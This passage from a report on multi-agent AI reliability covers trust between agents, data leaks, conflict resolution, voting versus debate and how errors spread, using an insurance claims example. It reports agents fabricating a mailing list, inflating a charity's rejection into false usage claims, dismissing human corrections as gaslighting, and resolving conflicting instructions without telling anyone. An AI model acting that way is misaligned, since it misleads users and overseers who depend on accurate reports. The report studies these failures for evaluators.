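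More checking did not make the teams safer. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the most but survived least often, in 43.8% of cases compared with 84.4% for GPT-5.1, and 99% of its deaths came from games in which nobody submitted a password. But the game penalizes delay severely, whereas an insurer can usually hold a doubtful claim for a day. The study also used simple arithmetic puzzles and only five to ten runs per condition with memory. Its method of varying one agent's record and counting who checks whom is more useful to an evaluator than its results are for choosing which models to buy.

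### The contact list that never existed

When agents trust one another, something one of them made up can become part of their shared record. AI Village's *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event* gives an example from a project by AI Digest, in which agents with their own computers and memories share a group chat and pursue open-ended goals. In June 2025, four of them were inviting people to a story reading in a San Francisco park.

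OpenAI's o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file, and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93". All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the contacts, although several people told them repeatedly that the list had never existed. Claude Opus 4 eventually tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox and produced a list of the agents and the project's helpdesk.

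Signing the message and the file would not have helped, because o3 did write the message and Sonnet did create the file. The file name looked like a second source for the list, but it came from the same made-up information. Requiring a source for the number 93 might have stopped the search on the first day, if an agent or a program had checked that source.

Christine Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* reports other cases from the same project. The charity Heifer International sent a polite, probably automated rejection of a benefits checker that the agents had built. The agents saved the reply to memory as proof that the tool was useful, and by the end of the campaign they were telling people that the charity used it to screen more than 100 million potential beneficiaries. In another case, agents treated a human correction about a non-existent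 document as gaslighting because their logs showed that they had searched for it, though the logs proved only that the search had taken place.

These are anecdotes about older models, and nobody has counted how often such things happen. They suggest that an insurer who finds a false entry has to correct the claim file and every summary that agents have made from it, rather than just tell the agents about the error.

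### Private data in messages and shared memory

An accurate record can still cause harm if it reaches an agent that doesn't need it. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured such leaks in 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical scenario contained 29 private details, of which the task required three. The study counted a leak whenever a private detail the task didn't require appeared in a message, shared memory or the final output.

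Private details leaked into messages between agents in 68.8% of runs, into shared memory in 46.7% and into the final output in 27.2%. A single agent leaked private details into its output more often, in 43.2% of runs. Dividing the work among agents therefore made leaks to users less common but spread more private data inside the system.

In El Yagoubi and colleagues' study, 41.7% of all runs leaked internally but not in the output. The paper incorrectly describes this figure as the share of violations that an audit of outputs alone misses. Such an audit would miss about 60% of the runs with any leak.

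The definition is strict, since it counts details that pass between two agents with the same owner and never reach an outsider. Half the scenarios included a simulated attack, and the models, among them GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old. For these reasons the rates are a poor forecast for the insurer, but it can use the same method, and the first place to use it would be the extract sent to the fraud checker's seller.

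Searching for exact words missed most leaks. Searches for unique markers found 8% of them, and adding searches for known formats, such as card numbers, raised this to 18%. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) explains that agents usually reword a task when they delegate it, while shared memory tends to hold each value in a typed field. Structured handoffs therefore make leaks easier to detect, though not necessarily rarer. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) shows that separate messages can also reveal something together that none reveals alone.

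### Checks for the evaluator

The evaluator should run these checks on a test copy of the claims system. She should include ordinary claims and count unnecessary refusals, because otherwise a system that rejects every message would get full marks.

To test for forged origin, the evaluator sends the payment agent three instructions that name the orchestrator as the sender. One is unsigned, one is signed by the document reader, and one is a genuine old instruction sent again. The agent should refuse all three, and the log should record the reason for each refusal.

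To test whether altered content is caught, she changes an amount or a condition at each handoff in turn and checks whether the receiver detects the change. She also puts an error into a source document before the orchestrator signs anything. The signature will be valid, so only an independent check can catch the error.

Testing for missing context takes more preparation, because she first has to list what each agent needs. She then removes one item, such as the start date of the policy, and checks whether the agent asks for it, returns "unknown" or invents a value. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can build other agents, distinguishes cases where the orchestrator never obtained the detail, had it but didn't pass it on, or passed it on to a sub-agent that still made the error. On a compliance task, products built after the orchestrator had failed to pass on a detail scored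 0.18 on average, against 0.44 for the rest. Other differences between the products may explain part of that gap.

An evaluator can test for stale records by correcting a claim's date of loss after the policy checker has read it but before payment. The system should reassess the claim. A day later, she searches the agents' notes and summaries for the old date, since an agent may read those instead of the corrected file.

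To test for unauthorised disclosure, she gives one agent an invented private detail that no other agent has, much as *Topology Matters* (2025) does. She then looks for the detail in messages, the claim file, tool calls, logs and the extract sent to the fraud checker. She uses a program to search the messages, but because agents paraphrase, she also needs a person or a language model to read a sample of them.

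## How disagreements between agents are resolved

Suppose the policy checker returns "pay $4,300" for the ruined floor, but this time the fraud checker returns "hold". Both messages are authentic and well formed, and the orchestrator has to decide what to do with the money.

The two verdicts may both be correct because they answer different questions. The policy checker found that the contract covers a burst hose, and the fraud checker found that the invoice looks forged. The policy checker's "pay" verdict only made sense if the damage was real. The insurer could remove this apparent conflict by having the policy checker return "covered if genuine" instead, but rewording verdicts won't resolve every conflict.

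### Four kinds of conflict

Agents disagree about facts when their claims can't both be true, and evidence can settle these disagreements. For example, the document reader may report that the hose burst on 14 March, while the fraud checker has a record that the plumber issued the invoice on 11 March.

An orchestrator can't settle a conflict between its own instructions. If an insurer's service rules require the orchestrator to pay covered claims within a day and its fraud rules require it to wait three days for an inspection, someone with authority over both rules has to decide which takes priority.

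Agents can also agree on every fact and still pursue competing goals. The insurer may have tuned its policy checker for fast settlement, while the company that sells the fraud checker is blamed for missed fraud but not for delays. The seller therefore has a reason to make its agent hold any doubtful claim. The insurer has to decide how many honest customers it will keep waiting to stop one forgery, but it can't retune an agent that another firm governs. Reid and colleagues expect misaligned incentives to cause new failures once agents from several organisations work together.

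Agents can cause errors by changing the same resource at the same time, even when they don't disagree. For example, the policy checker might open the claim file before the orchestrator adds the fraud checker's "hold", then save its older copy afterward. This erases the hold, and the payment goes out.

### Conflicts that nobody notices

A system can't resolve a conflict it hasn't detected. In *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) planted 73 contradictions in the documents for 11 due-diligence tasks by changing a number in some files but not others. GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 then wrote reports on the warning signs they found, with the same budget in each arrangement.

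| Arrangement | System read both figures | Orchestrator had both figures | Report flagged the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 50.2% | 50.2% | 16.2% |
| Orchestrator may delegate | 62.8% | 54.8% | 24.2% |
| Orchestrator must delegate | 68.7% | 24.4% | 13.2% |

With forced delegation, the agents found more of the evidence but then lost it, because sub-agents often left one of the two figures out of their reports. When a single sub-agent had read both figures, the delegating agents flagged 34.2% of conflicts, compared with 22.5% for one agent working alone on the same cases. When the figures had gone to different sub-agents, they flagged 10.0%, compared with 18.9% for the lone agent. Claude Haiku 5.5 was an exception to the average result and did slightly better with forced delegation than alone. An insurer that wants to catch mismatched dates should probably still give one agent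 every document that contains a date.

Models also fail to mention contradictions that they can recognise. In *Silent Arbitration* (2026), models given two incompatible instructions acknowledged the conflict in 72% of responses when asked about it directly. When they were just carrying out the task, they acknowledged the conflict in 22% of responses, hinted at some tension in 36% and gave no sign of a conflict in 42%. *ConInstruct* (2025) found a similar gap across six models.

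*Arbiter* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Code's instructions contained both "always" and "never" for the same tool. The model picked one, and nobody noticed because nothing visibly broke. The paper argues that the agent that resolves a conflict can't be the one that detects it. That claim is too strong, since a direct question often worked in *Silent Arbitration*. But it does suggest an easy precaution, which is to add a separate step before payment that compares the verdicts and reports only whether they conflict.

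### Seven ways to resolve a conflict

| Method | Input | Decision rule | Suitable conflicts | Characteristic failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed precedence | Verdicts and a ranking written in advance | The highest-ranked verdict wins | Incompatible instructions, or goals that the owner has already ranked | The top-ranked agent wins even when it is wrong |
| Orchestrator's decision | The sub-agents' reports | The orchestrator weighs the reports and chooses | Factual conflicts, if the reports include the evidence | It picks a side silently or without the decisive detail |
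| Voting | Separate answers to one question | The most common answer wins | Factual questions that several agents can answer independently | A shared error outvotes the right answer |
| Debate | Answers and arguments over several rounds | Agents revise, then vote or submit to a judge | Factual questions where an argument can expose a mistake | Agents converge on a wrong answer |
| Independent evidence check | The competing claims and a source outside the dispute | The claim that matches the source stands | Facts that someone can look up | The source repeats the original error, or no source exists |
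| Locking | Requests to change a resource | One agent at a time may change it | Simultaneous changes | Deadlock |
| Referral to a person | Verdicts, evidence and a deadline | A named person decides | Unranked goals or instructions, and costly or irreversible actions | Long queues and hurried approvals |

When one agent recommends "pay" and another recommends "hold", fixed precedence is the obvious choice. An ordinary program can apply the rule "hold overrides pay", and an auditor can check it. But the rule also delays genuine claims. Suppose 20 of 1,000 claims are forged, and the fraud checker flags 15 of those along with 5% of the 980 genuine ones. The insurer then holds 64 claims, 49 of them from honest customers. That may be acceptable if the insurer phones those customers the next morning, but not if they hear nothing for six weeks. The insurer therefore also has to specify what releases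 a hold.

A decision by the orchestrator is more flexible and harder to predict. *Multi-agent orchestration*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends a dedicated arbiter that acts only when agents conflict. It also recommends storing the arbiter's policies outside the arbiter program, which would let the insurer read and change them separately. This is engineering advice, and the guidance gives no measurements to support it. Whichever agent decides needs the evidence behind each verdict, because the verdicts alone give it no basis for choosing between "hold" and "pay".

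### Voting and shared errors

Voting requires several agents to answer the same question, so the policy checker and the fraud checker can't usefully vote against each other. The insurer could instead ask five reviewers whether the invoice is genuine. If each is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right when three, four or all five are right:

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 94.2%

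Now suppose that on 60% of claims all five share one judgement, perhaps because they run on the same model and stumble over the same blurred page. On those claims, five votes are worth one:

0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 94.2% ≈ 85.7%

The error rate falls from 20% to 14.3%, instead of to 5.8%, and the insurer still pays for five reviewers.

Using different models helps less than one might hope, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on average, compared with one-third if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figure was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% by chance.

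Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. In one unusual case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. Buying the fraud checker from another firm therefore does not guarantee that its errors will differ from those of the insurer's own agents.

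The 60% figure applies only to cases where both models are wrong. It doesn't measure how often models fail together, so it can't replace the invented 60% in the calculation above. It would be useless for a choice between "pay" and "hold", because two wrong reviewers always give the same wrong answer. The insurer needs to run its reviewers on claims with known outcomes and count how often they are wrong on the same claims.

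### A promise of 3.4 errors per million

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that breaks a job into small actions, runs each one five times on cheap models, and settles disagreements by voting. If the answers differ too much, the system adds more runs, up to 13. The paper reports 3.4 errors per million actions, the "Six Sigma" standard from manufacturing, using models that each err 5% of the time.

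The paper's appendix derives that number from the binomial formula used for the 94.2% above, which assumes independent errors. For 13 agents, the formula gives about 1.0 error per million; 3.4 is the target rather than the formula's result. The paper gives no count of trials, and Patel and colleagues would have had to check millions of actions against known answers to confirm such a rate by observation.

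They do consider correlated errors. If *p* is one agent's error rate, *ρ* the correlation between agents' errors and *P*(independent) the error rate of an independent vote, their bound is

*P*(system) ≤ (1 − *ρ*) × *P*(independent) + *ρ* × *p*

The paper reports a correlation of about 0.08 between models from different families. With *p* = 0.05, the last term of its bound alone is 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.004, or 4,000 errors per million, and adding agents does not reduce it. The true rate could be lower, since this is an upper bound, but the bound does not guarantee anything close to 3.4 errors per million. The paper also puts the tolerable correlation at about 0.99, but solving its bound for *ρ* gives roughly 0.00005 for 13 agents.

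An error rate of 0.4% would still be far better than 5%, so voting may well be worthwhile here. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting can't correct mistakes that all the models share. The extra runs don't help with those mistakes either, because five agents that agree on a wrong answer never trigger them.

### Debate against voting

Debate could do more than voting to resolve disagreements, because one reviewer might point out to the others that an invoice number has too many digits. Experiments so far show small gains at best.

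Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, tested five copies of a model on seven benchmarks, covering subjects including arithmetic, medicine, logic and common sense. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, tested five copies of GPT-4o on 4,900 hard multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, tested three copies of each of three small open models on questions about knowledge, values and safety, and scored accuracy where a reference answer existed.

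| Study | Agents | Accuracy after debate, compared with a vote on the first answers |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 5 × Qwen2.5-7B | −3.1 points |
| Choi and colleagues | 5 × Llama3.1-8B | −3.1 points |
| Hao and colleagues | 5 × GPT-4o | +1.1 points |
| Batra and colleagues | 3 × Qwen3.5-9B | +1.2 points |
| Batra and colleagues | 3 × Llama-3.1-8B | +0.5 points (could be chance) |
| Batra and colleagues | 3 × Gemma-4-E4B | +1.2 points |

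Choi and colleagues' figures are for two rounds of debate in which every agent saw every other agent's answer. For Qwen, debate scored lower than voting overall only because of arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and debate 76%. The two methods scored almost the same on average across the other six benchmarks. Debates in which a central agent combined the answers did even worse, averaging below a single agent, which suggests that leaving every dispute to the orchestrator may work poorly.

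Choi and colleagues explain the weak results with a model of belief. Suppose an agent gives the right answer a weight of 4 and the wrong answer a weight of 1, so its belief in the right answer is 80%. It then reads one answer from a peer with the same beliefs and adds 1 to the weight of that answer. The peer is right 80% of the time, so the agent's expected belief becomes

0.8 × 5/6 + 0.2 × 4/6 = 80%

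If agents count each other's answers without judging them, their exchange is a martingale, a process that produces no change on average. Real agents seem to judge a little. In the experiment by Hao and colleagues, agents that were wrong and had at least one correct peer switched to a correct answer in 40.4% of cases after reading their peers' reasoning. Agents that were right switched to a wrong answer in 32.1% of cases, after adjusting for how many peers backed the agent's first answer.

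Hao and colleagues compared debate between agents with having each agent reconsider its answer without seeing the others'. The majority answer was correct 77.35% of the time with both methods, but debate used 57% more tokens. In 107 cases the majority was right after debate and wrong after solitary reconsideration, and in another 107 the reverse was true.

Much of the apparent persuasion between agents was instability in their answers. When agents reconsidered on their own the questions they had disagreed about, 37% of answers changed. Of the answers that stayed the same, 29.3% switched to a peer's answer when the agent saw the others' choices without their reasons. Of these 960 switches, 349 corrected an error, 295 introduced one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

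A single correct agent had little effect on the others. In a version with constructed answers, agents were right 5.6% of the time when none of their four peers was right, 14.0% when one was, 61.2% when two were and 89.2% when three were. If only the fraud checker has noticed the forgery, the other agents may disregard its objection in a debate.

Debate also makes errors harder to spot. In all three models that Batra and colleagues tested, it produced more unanimous wrong answers than solitary reconsideration did, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points. They express the loss of independence as a number of effective voters. For three agents whose correctness has correlation *ρ*, it is

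3 ÷ (1 + 2*ρ*)

After twelve rounds of debate on questions they initially disagreed on, three agents were worth 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for agents that reconsidered alone. The insurer's five reviewers shared 60% of their judgements, so the equivalent formula for five voters, 5 ÷ (1 + 4*ρ*) with *ρ* = 0.6, gives them a value of about 1.5.

These studies mostly used small or old models, and every group in the table consisted of copies of one model. Agents with different evidence might gain more from talking. A reasonable default for the insurer is to log each reviewer's answer before any of them sees another's, and to allow debate only if it does better than a vote on those initial answers when tested on the insurer's own claims.

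### Evidence checks, locks and referral

An independent check is usually the best way to settle a factual conflict, because it doesn't depend on which agent argues better. *CLASHarness* (2026) tests whether an agent can make such a check, using 600 computer tasks in which other agents make competing claims about a system. The agent under test has to investigate the system and then act, for example by changing a configuration. In 346 of the tasks, the decisive fact appears only in an image, so a text search won't find it.

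If agents disagree about whether to pay or hold a plumber's invoice, the system could check with an outside source, such as the plumber, using a phone number that doesn't come from the invoice. It also needs a rule for when the check finds nothing, because an unanswered call doesn't support either decision.

To prevent simultaneous changes, the claim file needs a lock, which lets only one agent change it at a time. But locks can cause a deadlock. If the orchestrator has locked the claim file and is waiting for the customer record, while the payment agent has locked the customer record and is waiting for the claim file, neither can continue.

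*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested agents on the classic dining philosophers problem. Five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left, they all wait forever for the other one. When the agents acted simultaneously and couldn't communicate, the share of runs that deadlocked ranged from 25% for GPT-5.2 to 90% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agents that moved at random deadlocked in 13.3% of runs.

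A better procedure prevented deadlocks without a change of model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompting some agents to take the left fork first and others the right cut the deadlock rate from 90% to zero. Three rounds of messages before each move also eliminated deadlocks, but a single round only lowered the rate to 86.7%. Each condition had only 20 or 30 runs, so the exact rates are uncertain. The insurer's equivalent is a rule, enforced by a program, that every agent locks the claim file before the customer record.

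Locks should also expire, in case an agent crashes while holding one. A version number on the file protects against an agent that resumes work late, because the system can reject any save based on an outdated copy. This check would have preserved the lost "hold", though neither locks nor version numbers show which agent was right.

Conflicts that no rule covers should go to a person, as AWS also recommends. The claims handler needs both verdicts, the evidence behind each, a deadline and a default if nobody responds. For a suspicious invoice, the default should be to withhold payment. Reviewing all 64 holds from the earlier example at ten minutes each would take her more than ten hours, and she might start approving claims without reading them.

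### Testing with planted conflicts

An evaluator can plant conflicts whose correct outcome she knows, with one conflict in each test claim. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the same restriction, which makes it clear what the system was responding to. For the claims system she might use these cases:

| Planted conflict | Correct outcome |
|---|---|
| Two documents give different dates of loss, one before the policy began | The system obtains better evidence or refers the claim before paying |
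| One rule requires payment today, another an inspection first | The rule the insurer has ranked higher prevails, or a handler decides |
| "Covered" and "hold", with a forged invoice | No payment |
| "Covered" and "hold", with a genuine invoice | Payment after the check clears the claim |
| A hold arrives while another agent is saving the file | The hold survives |

A stand-in for the fraud checker returns the planted "hold". The evaluator should mix these claims with ordinary ones and also count false alarms. She then measures five things.

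Detection is the share of planted conflicts that the system flags. Correct resolution is the share that ends in the known right outcome, and evaluators should report it separately for conflicts the system flagged and those it missed. Suppose the system flags 40 of 100 conflicts and resolves 35 of them correctly, then picks a side without comment in the other 60 and happens to be right in 30. Reporting only "65% correct" would hide that nearly half of the successes were luck. *DiscernBench* (2026) passes the recommendations of three specialist agents to a final agent and checks whether that agent does better on disputed cases than a simple majority of the specialists would have done.

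Delay is the time from the first conflicting message to a decision. The longest delays matter more than the average, because a few claims may be stuck for weeks. To measure deadlock, an evaluator sends in several claims that need the same records, crashes an agent while it holds a lock, and counts the runs that reach no decision before the deadline. The evaluator should also record how many claims the system completes, since it could avoid deadlock by doing almost nothing.

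The last measure is whether the system discloses the disagreement. If it pays despite a "hold", the final report should state who objected, on what grounds and why the objection failed. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) sorts replies into those that flag a conflict, those that hedge and those that stay silent, and notes that a model can name a conflict and still choose one option without resolving it. The evaluator therefore has to score disclosure and resolution separately.

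Agreement between agents is not a good measure of success. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had committees of two or three models, including versions of GPT-5.6, discuss 50 opinion questions. Under instructions to be friendly, 70.7% to 96.3% of replies expressed strong agreement, depending on the committee. Under hostile instructions, 9.5% to 19.3% did. Yet in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons, a member ended with the option it had chosen at the start. The stated agreement mostly reflected the tone the prompt requested.

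The claims system could likewise reach perfect agreement by losing the fraud checker's message, or by letting the other agents persuade a correct dissenter to change its answer. The share of unanimous decisions that are wrong is more informative than the rate of agreement. To see whether discussion caused these errors, the evaluator also needs the answers the agents gave before they read one another's.

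## How one agent's error spreads to others

One misread number can lead every agent to support a wrong decision. Suppose the document reader makes the initial error by reading the $1,800 flooring quote as $4,800. It transmits the error by returning the figure to the orchestrator, which writes it into the claim file. The policy checker accepts the figure without opening the quote, subtracts the $500 excess and returns "$4,300 payable". The error is amplified when the figure enters the extract for the fraud checker and the customer's claims history, which the insurer will use to price her renewal. Unless somebody compares the payment with the quote, the insurer will overpay by $3,000.

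A cascade of this kind can stop at several points. If 90% of such misreadings reach the policy checker, it accepts 80% of those, and the last check before payment misses 70% of what remains, the share that ends in a wrong payment is

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 50%

Halving any one of the three percentages halves the harm, so the insurer can work on whichever is cheapest to change.

### Cascades and shared causes

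Several agents can also fail together without one passing an error to another. Suppose the document reader and the policy checker run on the same model, and a faulty update makes that model confuse 1 and 4. The document reader misreads quotes, and the policy checker misreads the excess in the contract. The log would show two wrong agents on the same morning, much as it would in a cascade.

Reid and colleagues' 2025 report distinguishes "cascading reliability failures", in which one agent's error spreads to others, from "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs. An investigator can tell them apart by giving the policy checker a correct claim file. If the checker returns the right amount, it had inherited the error. If it still gets the excess wrong, it has a fault of its own, and the investigator should look for something the two agents share.

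The remedies differ too. A check between the two agents can stop a cascade, but it can't fix a bad update that affects both, and the check may also fail if it runs on the same model. The insurer has to restore the previous version of the model to end the shared failure.

### A chain with correction

The simple reliability product, used earlier for a line of agents, assumes that nobody corrects anything. A recurrence can add correction. Let *x*(*t*) be the chance that the output of stage *t* is wrong, *e* the chance that an agent makes a new error, and *d* the chance that it corrects an error it has inherited. Then

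*x*(*t*+1) = (1 − *d*)*x*(*t*) + [1 − (1 − *d*)*x*(*t*)]*e*

The first part is the chance that an inherited error survives. The second is the chance that no inherited error survives but the agent makes a new one. With *x*(1) = *e* = 5%, four stages give these results:

| Stage | Chance of a wrong output, *d* = 0 | Chance of a wrong output, *d* = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 8.3% |
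| 3 | 14.3% | 10.5% |
| 4 | 18.5% | 12.0% |

Correction matters more as the chain gets longer. Without it, the chance of a wrong output climbs toward 100%. With *d* = 30%, it levels off at

*e* ÷ [1 − (1 − *d*)(1 − *e*)] ≈ 14.9%

The formula assumes that each agent receives one input, from the agent before it, and that every output is either right or wrong. It also assumes that *e* and *d* are the same at every stage, that new errors occur independently of old ones, and that errors never cancel out. A constant *d* is probably the least realistic assumption. The document reader can look at the quote again, but the payment agent receives only an amount, so an error gets harder to correct at stages further from the evidence.

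An agent that looks for mistakes may also "correct" things that were right, which raises *e*. If correcting 30% of inherited errors raised the later agents' own error rate from 5% to about 8.4%, the final figure would return to 18.5%, leaving the insurer no better off.

### A planner, an executor and a critic

In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) measured both effects in a chain of three agents. A planner proposed an answer, an executor solved the task after seeing that answer, and a critic reviewed the result. Barrak tested eight arrangements of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 673 multiple-choice questions about code, logic and school and university entrance exams.

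The table gives results for the exam questions when agents used a structured format for each handoff. The last column averages the published accuracies for the arrangements that began with each planner.

| Planner | Wrong after the planner | Wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.5% | 16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.4% | 11.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.4% | 7.2% |

The later agents removed more than half of GPT-4o's errors but almost none of Gemini's, partly because the stronger Claude and Gemini followed GPT-4o in one of its two arrangements. That arrangement answered 90.9% of questions correctly, compared with 77.2% when GPT-4o filled all three roles. Gemini alone answered 92.4% correctly, slightly more than the three models together.

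Some agents corrected far more errors than they introduced. As executor, Claude had a repair rate of 10.0% and a harm rate of 0.25%, where harm means turning a right answer into a wrong one. As critic, the same model had a repair rate of 3.0% and a harm rate of 1.9%. Barrak does not specify whether these are shares of all questions or only of those that could be repaired or harmed, so they can't serve as values of *d* and *e*. But the difference between roles suggests that evaluators should measure both rates for each role, since a model that works well in one may help little in another.

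Barrak also compared the structured handoffs with a simple pipeline that passed on only the question and the current answer. The structured handoffs raised accuracy in 17 of 24 comparisons, left it unchanged in two and lowered it in five. The largest loss was 2.3 percentage points. The largest gain was 36.2 points, with three copies of Claude on the coding questions. The paper concludes that structured handoffs prevent cascades, but most of this gain seems to come from a better first answer, perhaps because of the prompt or the required format, rather than from later agents catching errors. Claude alone answered 53.5% of the coding questions correctly, but as planner in the structured pipelines it answered about 96% correctly before any other agent had seen the question.

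The paper's claim that unstructured pipelines reduce accuracy also needs qualifying. When all three agents ran on the same model, the simple pipeline was less accurate than that model alone in only two of nine cases, both with Gemini. The structured pipeline cost two to three times as much as a single model and took roughly eight to ten times as long. An insurer can grade test claims against known answers, as Barrak did, but its live claims are rarely multiple-choice questions.

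### From a chain to a network

In a chain, each agent passes its error to one other agent. The claims system is a network, and four features of a network affect how far an error spreads.

- **Recipients.** If the orchestrator sends the misread $4,800 to three agents, three of them can act on it.
- **Acceptance.** A recipient that opens the quote may reject the figure. One that reads the same figure from several agents is more likely to accept it, even if they all copied it from one place.
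- **Loops.** An error passes through a one-way chain once. If the orchestrator sends the policy checker's result back to the document reader for confirmation, the error gets another chance to spread, and the document reader may now treat it as established.
- **Central agents.** Most messages in the claims system pass through the orchestrator, so an error there can reach everyone.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, put these features into one model. It follows a single false claim through a network. Let *sᵢ*(*t*) be the chance that agent *i* has accepted the claim at round *t*, *β* the chance that one message from an affected agent persuades its reader, and *δ* the chance that an affected agent drops the claim in a given round. Then

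*sᵢ*(*t*+1) = (1 − *δ*)*sᵢ*(*t*) + [1 − *sᵢ*(*t*)] × [1 − Π(1 − *β* *sⱼ*(*t*))]

The product Π runs over every agent *j* whose output agent *i* reads. If *β* is 30%, an agent that reads one affected colleague has a 30% chance of accepting the claim. With three affected colleagues, the chance is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, because the model treats each message as a separate attempt at persuasion.

While few agents have accepted the claim, it tends to spread if

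*β* × *ρ*(*A*) > *δ*

Here *A* is the table of which agent reads which, and *ρ*(*A*) is its spectral radius, which measures how strongly the connections feed back into one another. For an orchestrator that exchanges messages with four sub-agents, *ρ*(*A*) is 2. If all five agents exchanged messages with one another, it would be 4.

The shared claim file puts the insurer's system between these values. The orchestrator and the three sub-agents that the insurer built can read one another's entries, while the fraud checker still communicates only with the orchestrator. This raises *ρ*(*A*) from 2 to about 3.1. With an invented *β* of 10% and *δ* of 25%, a false claim would tend to die out without the file, because *βρ*(*A*) is 0.20, which is less than *δ*, and to spread with it, because *βρ*(*A*) rises to 0.31. The insurer could change the outcome by limiting which fields each agent reads, without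 changing any model.

In a one-way chain without loops, *ρ*(*A*) is zero, so the test never predicts growth, but an error can travel from the first agent to the last. Xie and colleagues describe the test as a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

### One false notice in six frameworks

Xie and colleagues fitted the model to observed runs with networks of different shapes:

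| Shape | *β* | *δ* | Agents that had accepted the claim at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central hub | 0.67 | 0.000 | 100% |
| Layers in sequence | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92.0% |
| Layers with links within each layer | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82.3% |
| Everyone connected | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98.2% |

The curves fit well, but the researchers chose *β* and *δ* to match the same runs, which is easier than predicting new ones. The very low values of *δ* are more informative, because they show that agents hardly ever dropped the claim once they had accepted it. When *δ* is that close to zero, the test for early growth is positive for almost any network with a loop, so a designer can't use it to choose between such networks.

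Xie and colleagues tested how an ordinary mistake spreads by placing a plausible but outdated notice about a data source in one agent's standing instructions. They did this in six frameworks for building multi-agent systems. In five, every agent had accepted the notice by the end, even where one agent's job was to review the others' work. This is close to a worst case, and a misread quote might spread less, because agents are built to follow their standing instructions and the notice stayed in the affected agent's context throughout.

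How far an error spread depended heavily on where it started. In two frameworks with a central hub, an error that started at the hub spread to 100%, while one that started at a worker reached 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph.

They also say that errors are harder to correct later, an effect they call "consensus inertia". When they intervened at step 2, 4 or 6, the system had already produced an average of 1.0, 2.9 or 3.9 rounds of contaminated work, respectively. Waiting therefore leaves more to clean up, but the measure counts only what happened before the intervention, so it can't show whether agents resist correction more strongly later on.

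In another experiment, an outsider introduced a false claim through an ordinary message. The claim rarely affected the final result when it was stated bluntly. When it resembled a credible workplace message, it affected the result in 77% to 100% of runs in five frameworks and 32% to 52% of runs in CrewAI. LangGraph connects its agents in the same pattern as CrewAI, but its rate was at or near 100%. An evaluator therefore can't use a diagram of a system's connections to predict how well the system resists false claims, and has to test the product itself.

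### What "error amplification" measures

The best-known figures on how errors spread between agents come from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025). The paper compared a single agent with four multi-agent designs in 260 configurations, using six sets of tasks and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the independent design, agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs without comparing them. In the centralised design, an orchestrator directed the other agents and checked their work. In the decentralised design, agents debated with one another. The hybrid design combined an orchestrator with some direct exchange between agents.

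The paper's introduction and conclusion emphasise a "trace-level" error amplification of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for centralised ones. These figures estimate how much extra computational work results from coordination failures, based on an analysis of the text that agents produce during a run. They do not measure the increase in wrong answers. The researchers use one value per design for all six sets of tasks.

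A separate "task-level" factor compares the shares of failed tasks:

*A* = (failure rate of the multi-agent system) ÷ (failure rate of the single agent)

Kim and colleagues put this at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. Applying the definition to their overall success rates gives somewhat lower values (last column below), possibly because they averaged differently.

| Design | Trace-level factor | Average success | Task-level factor |
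|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |

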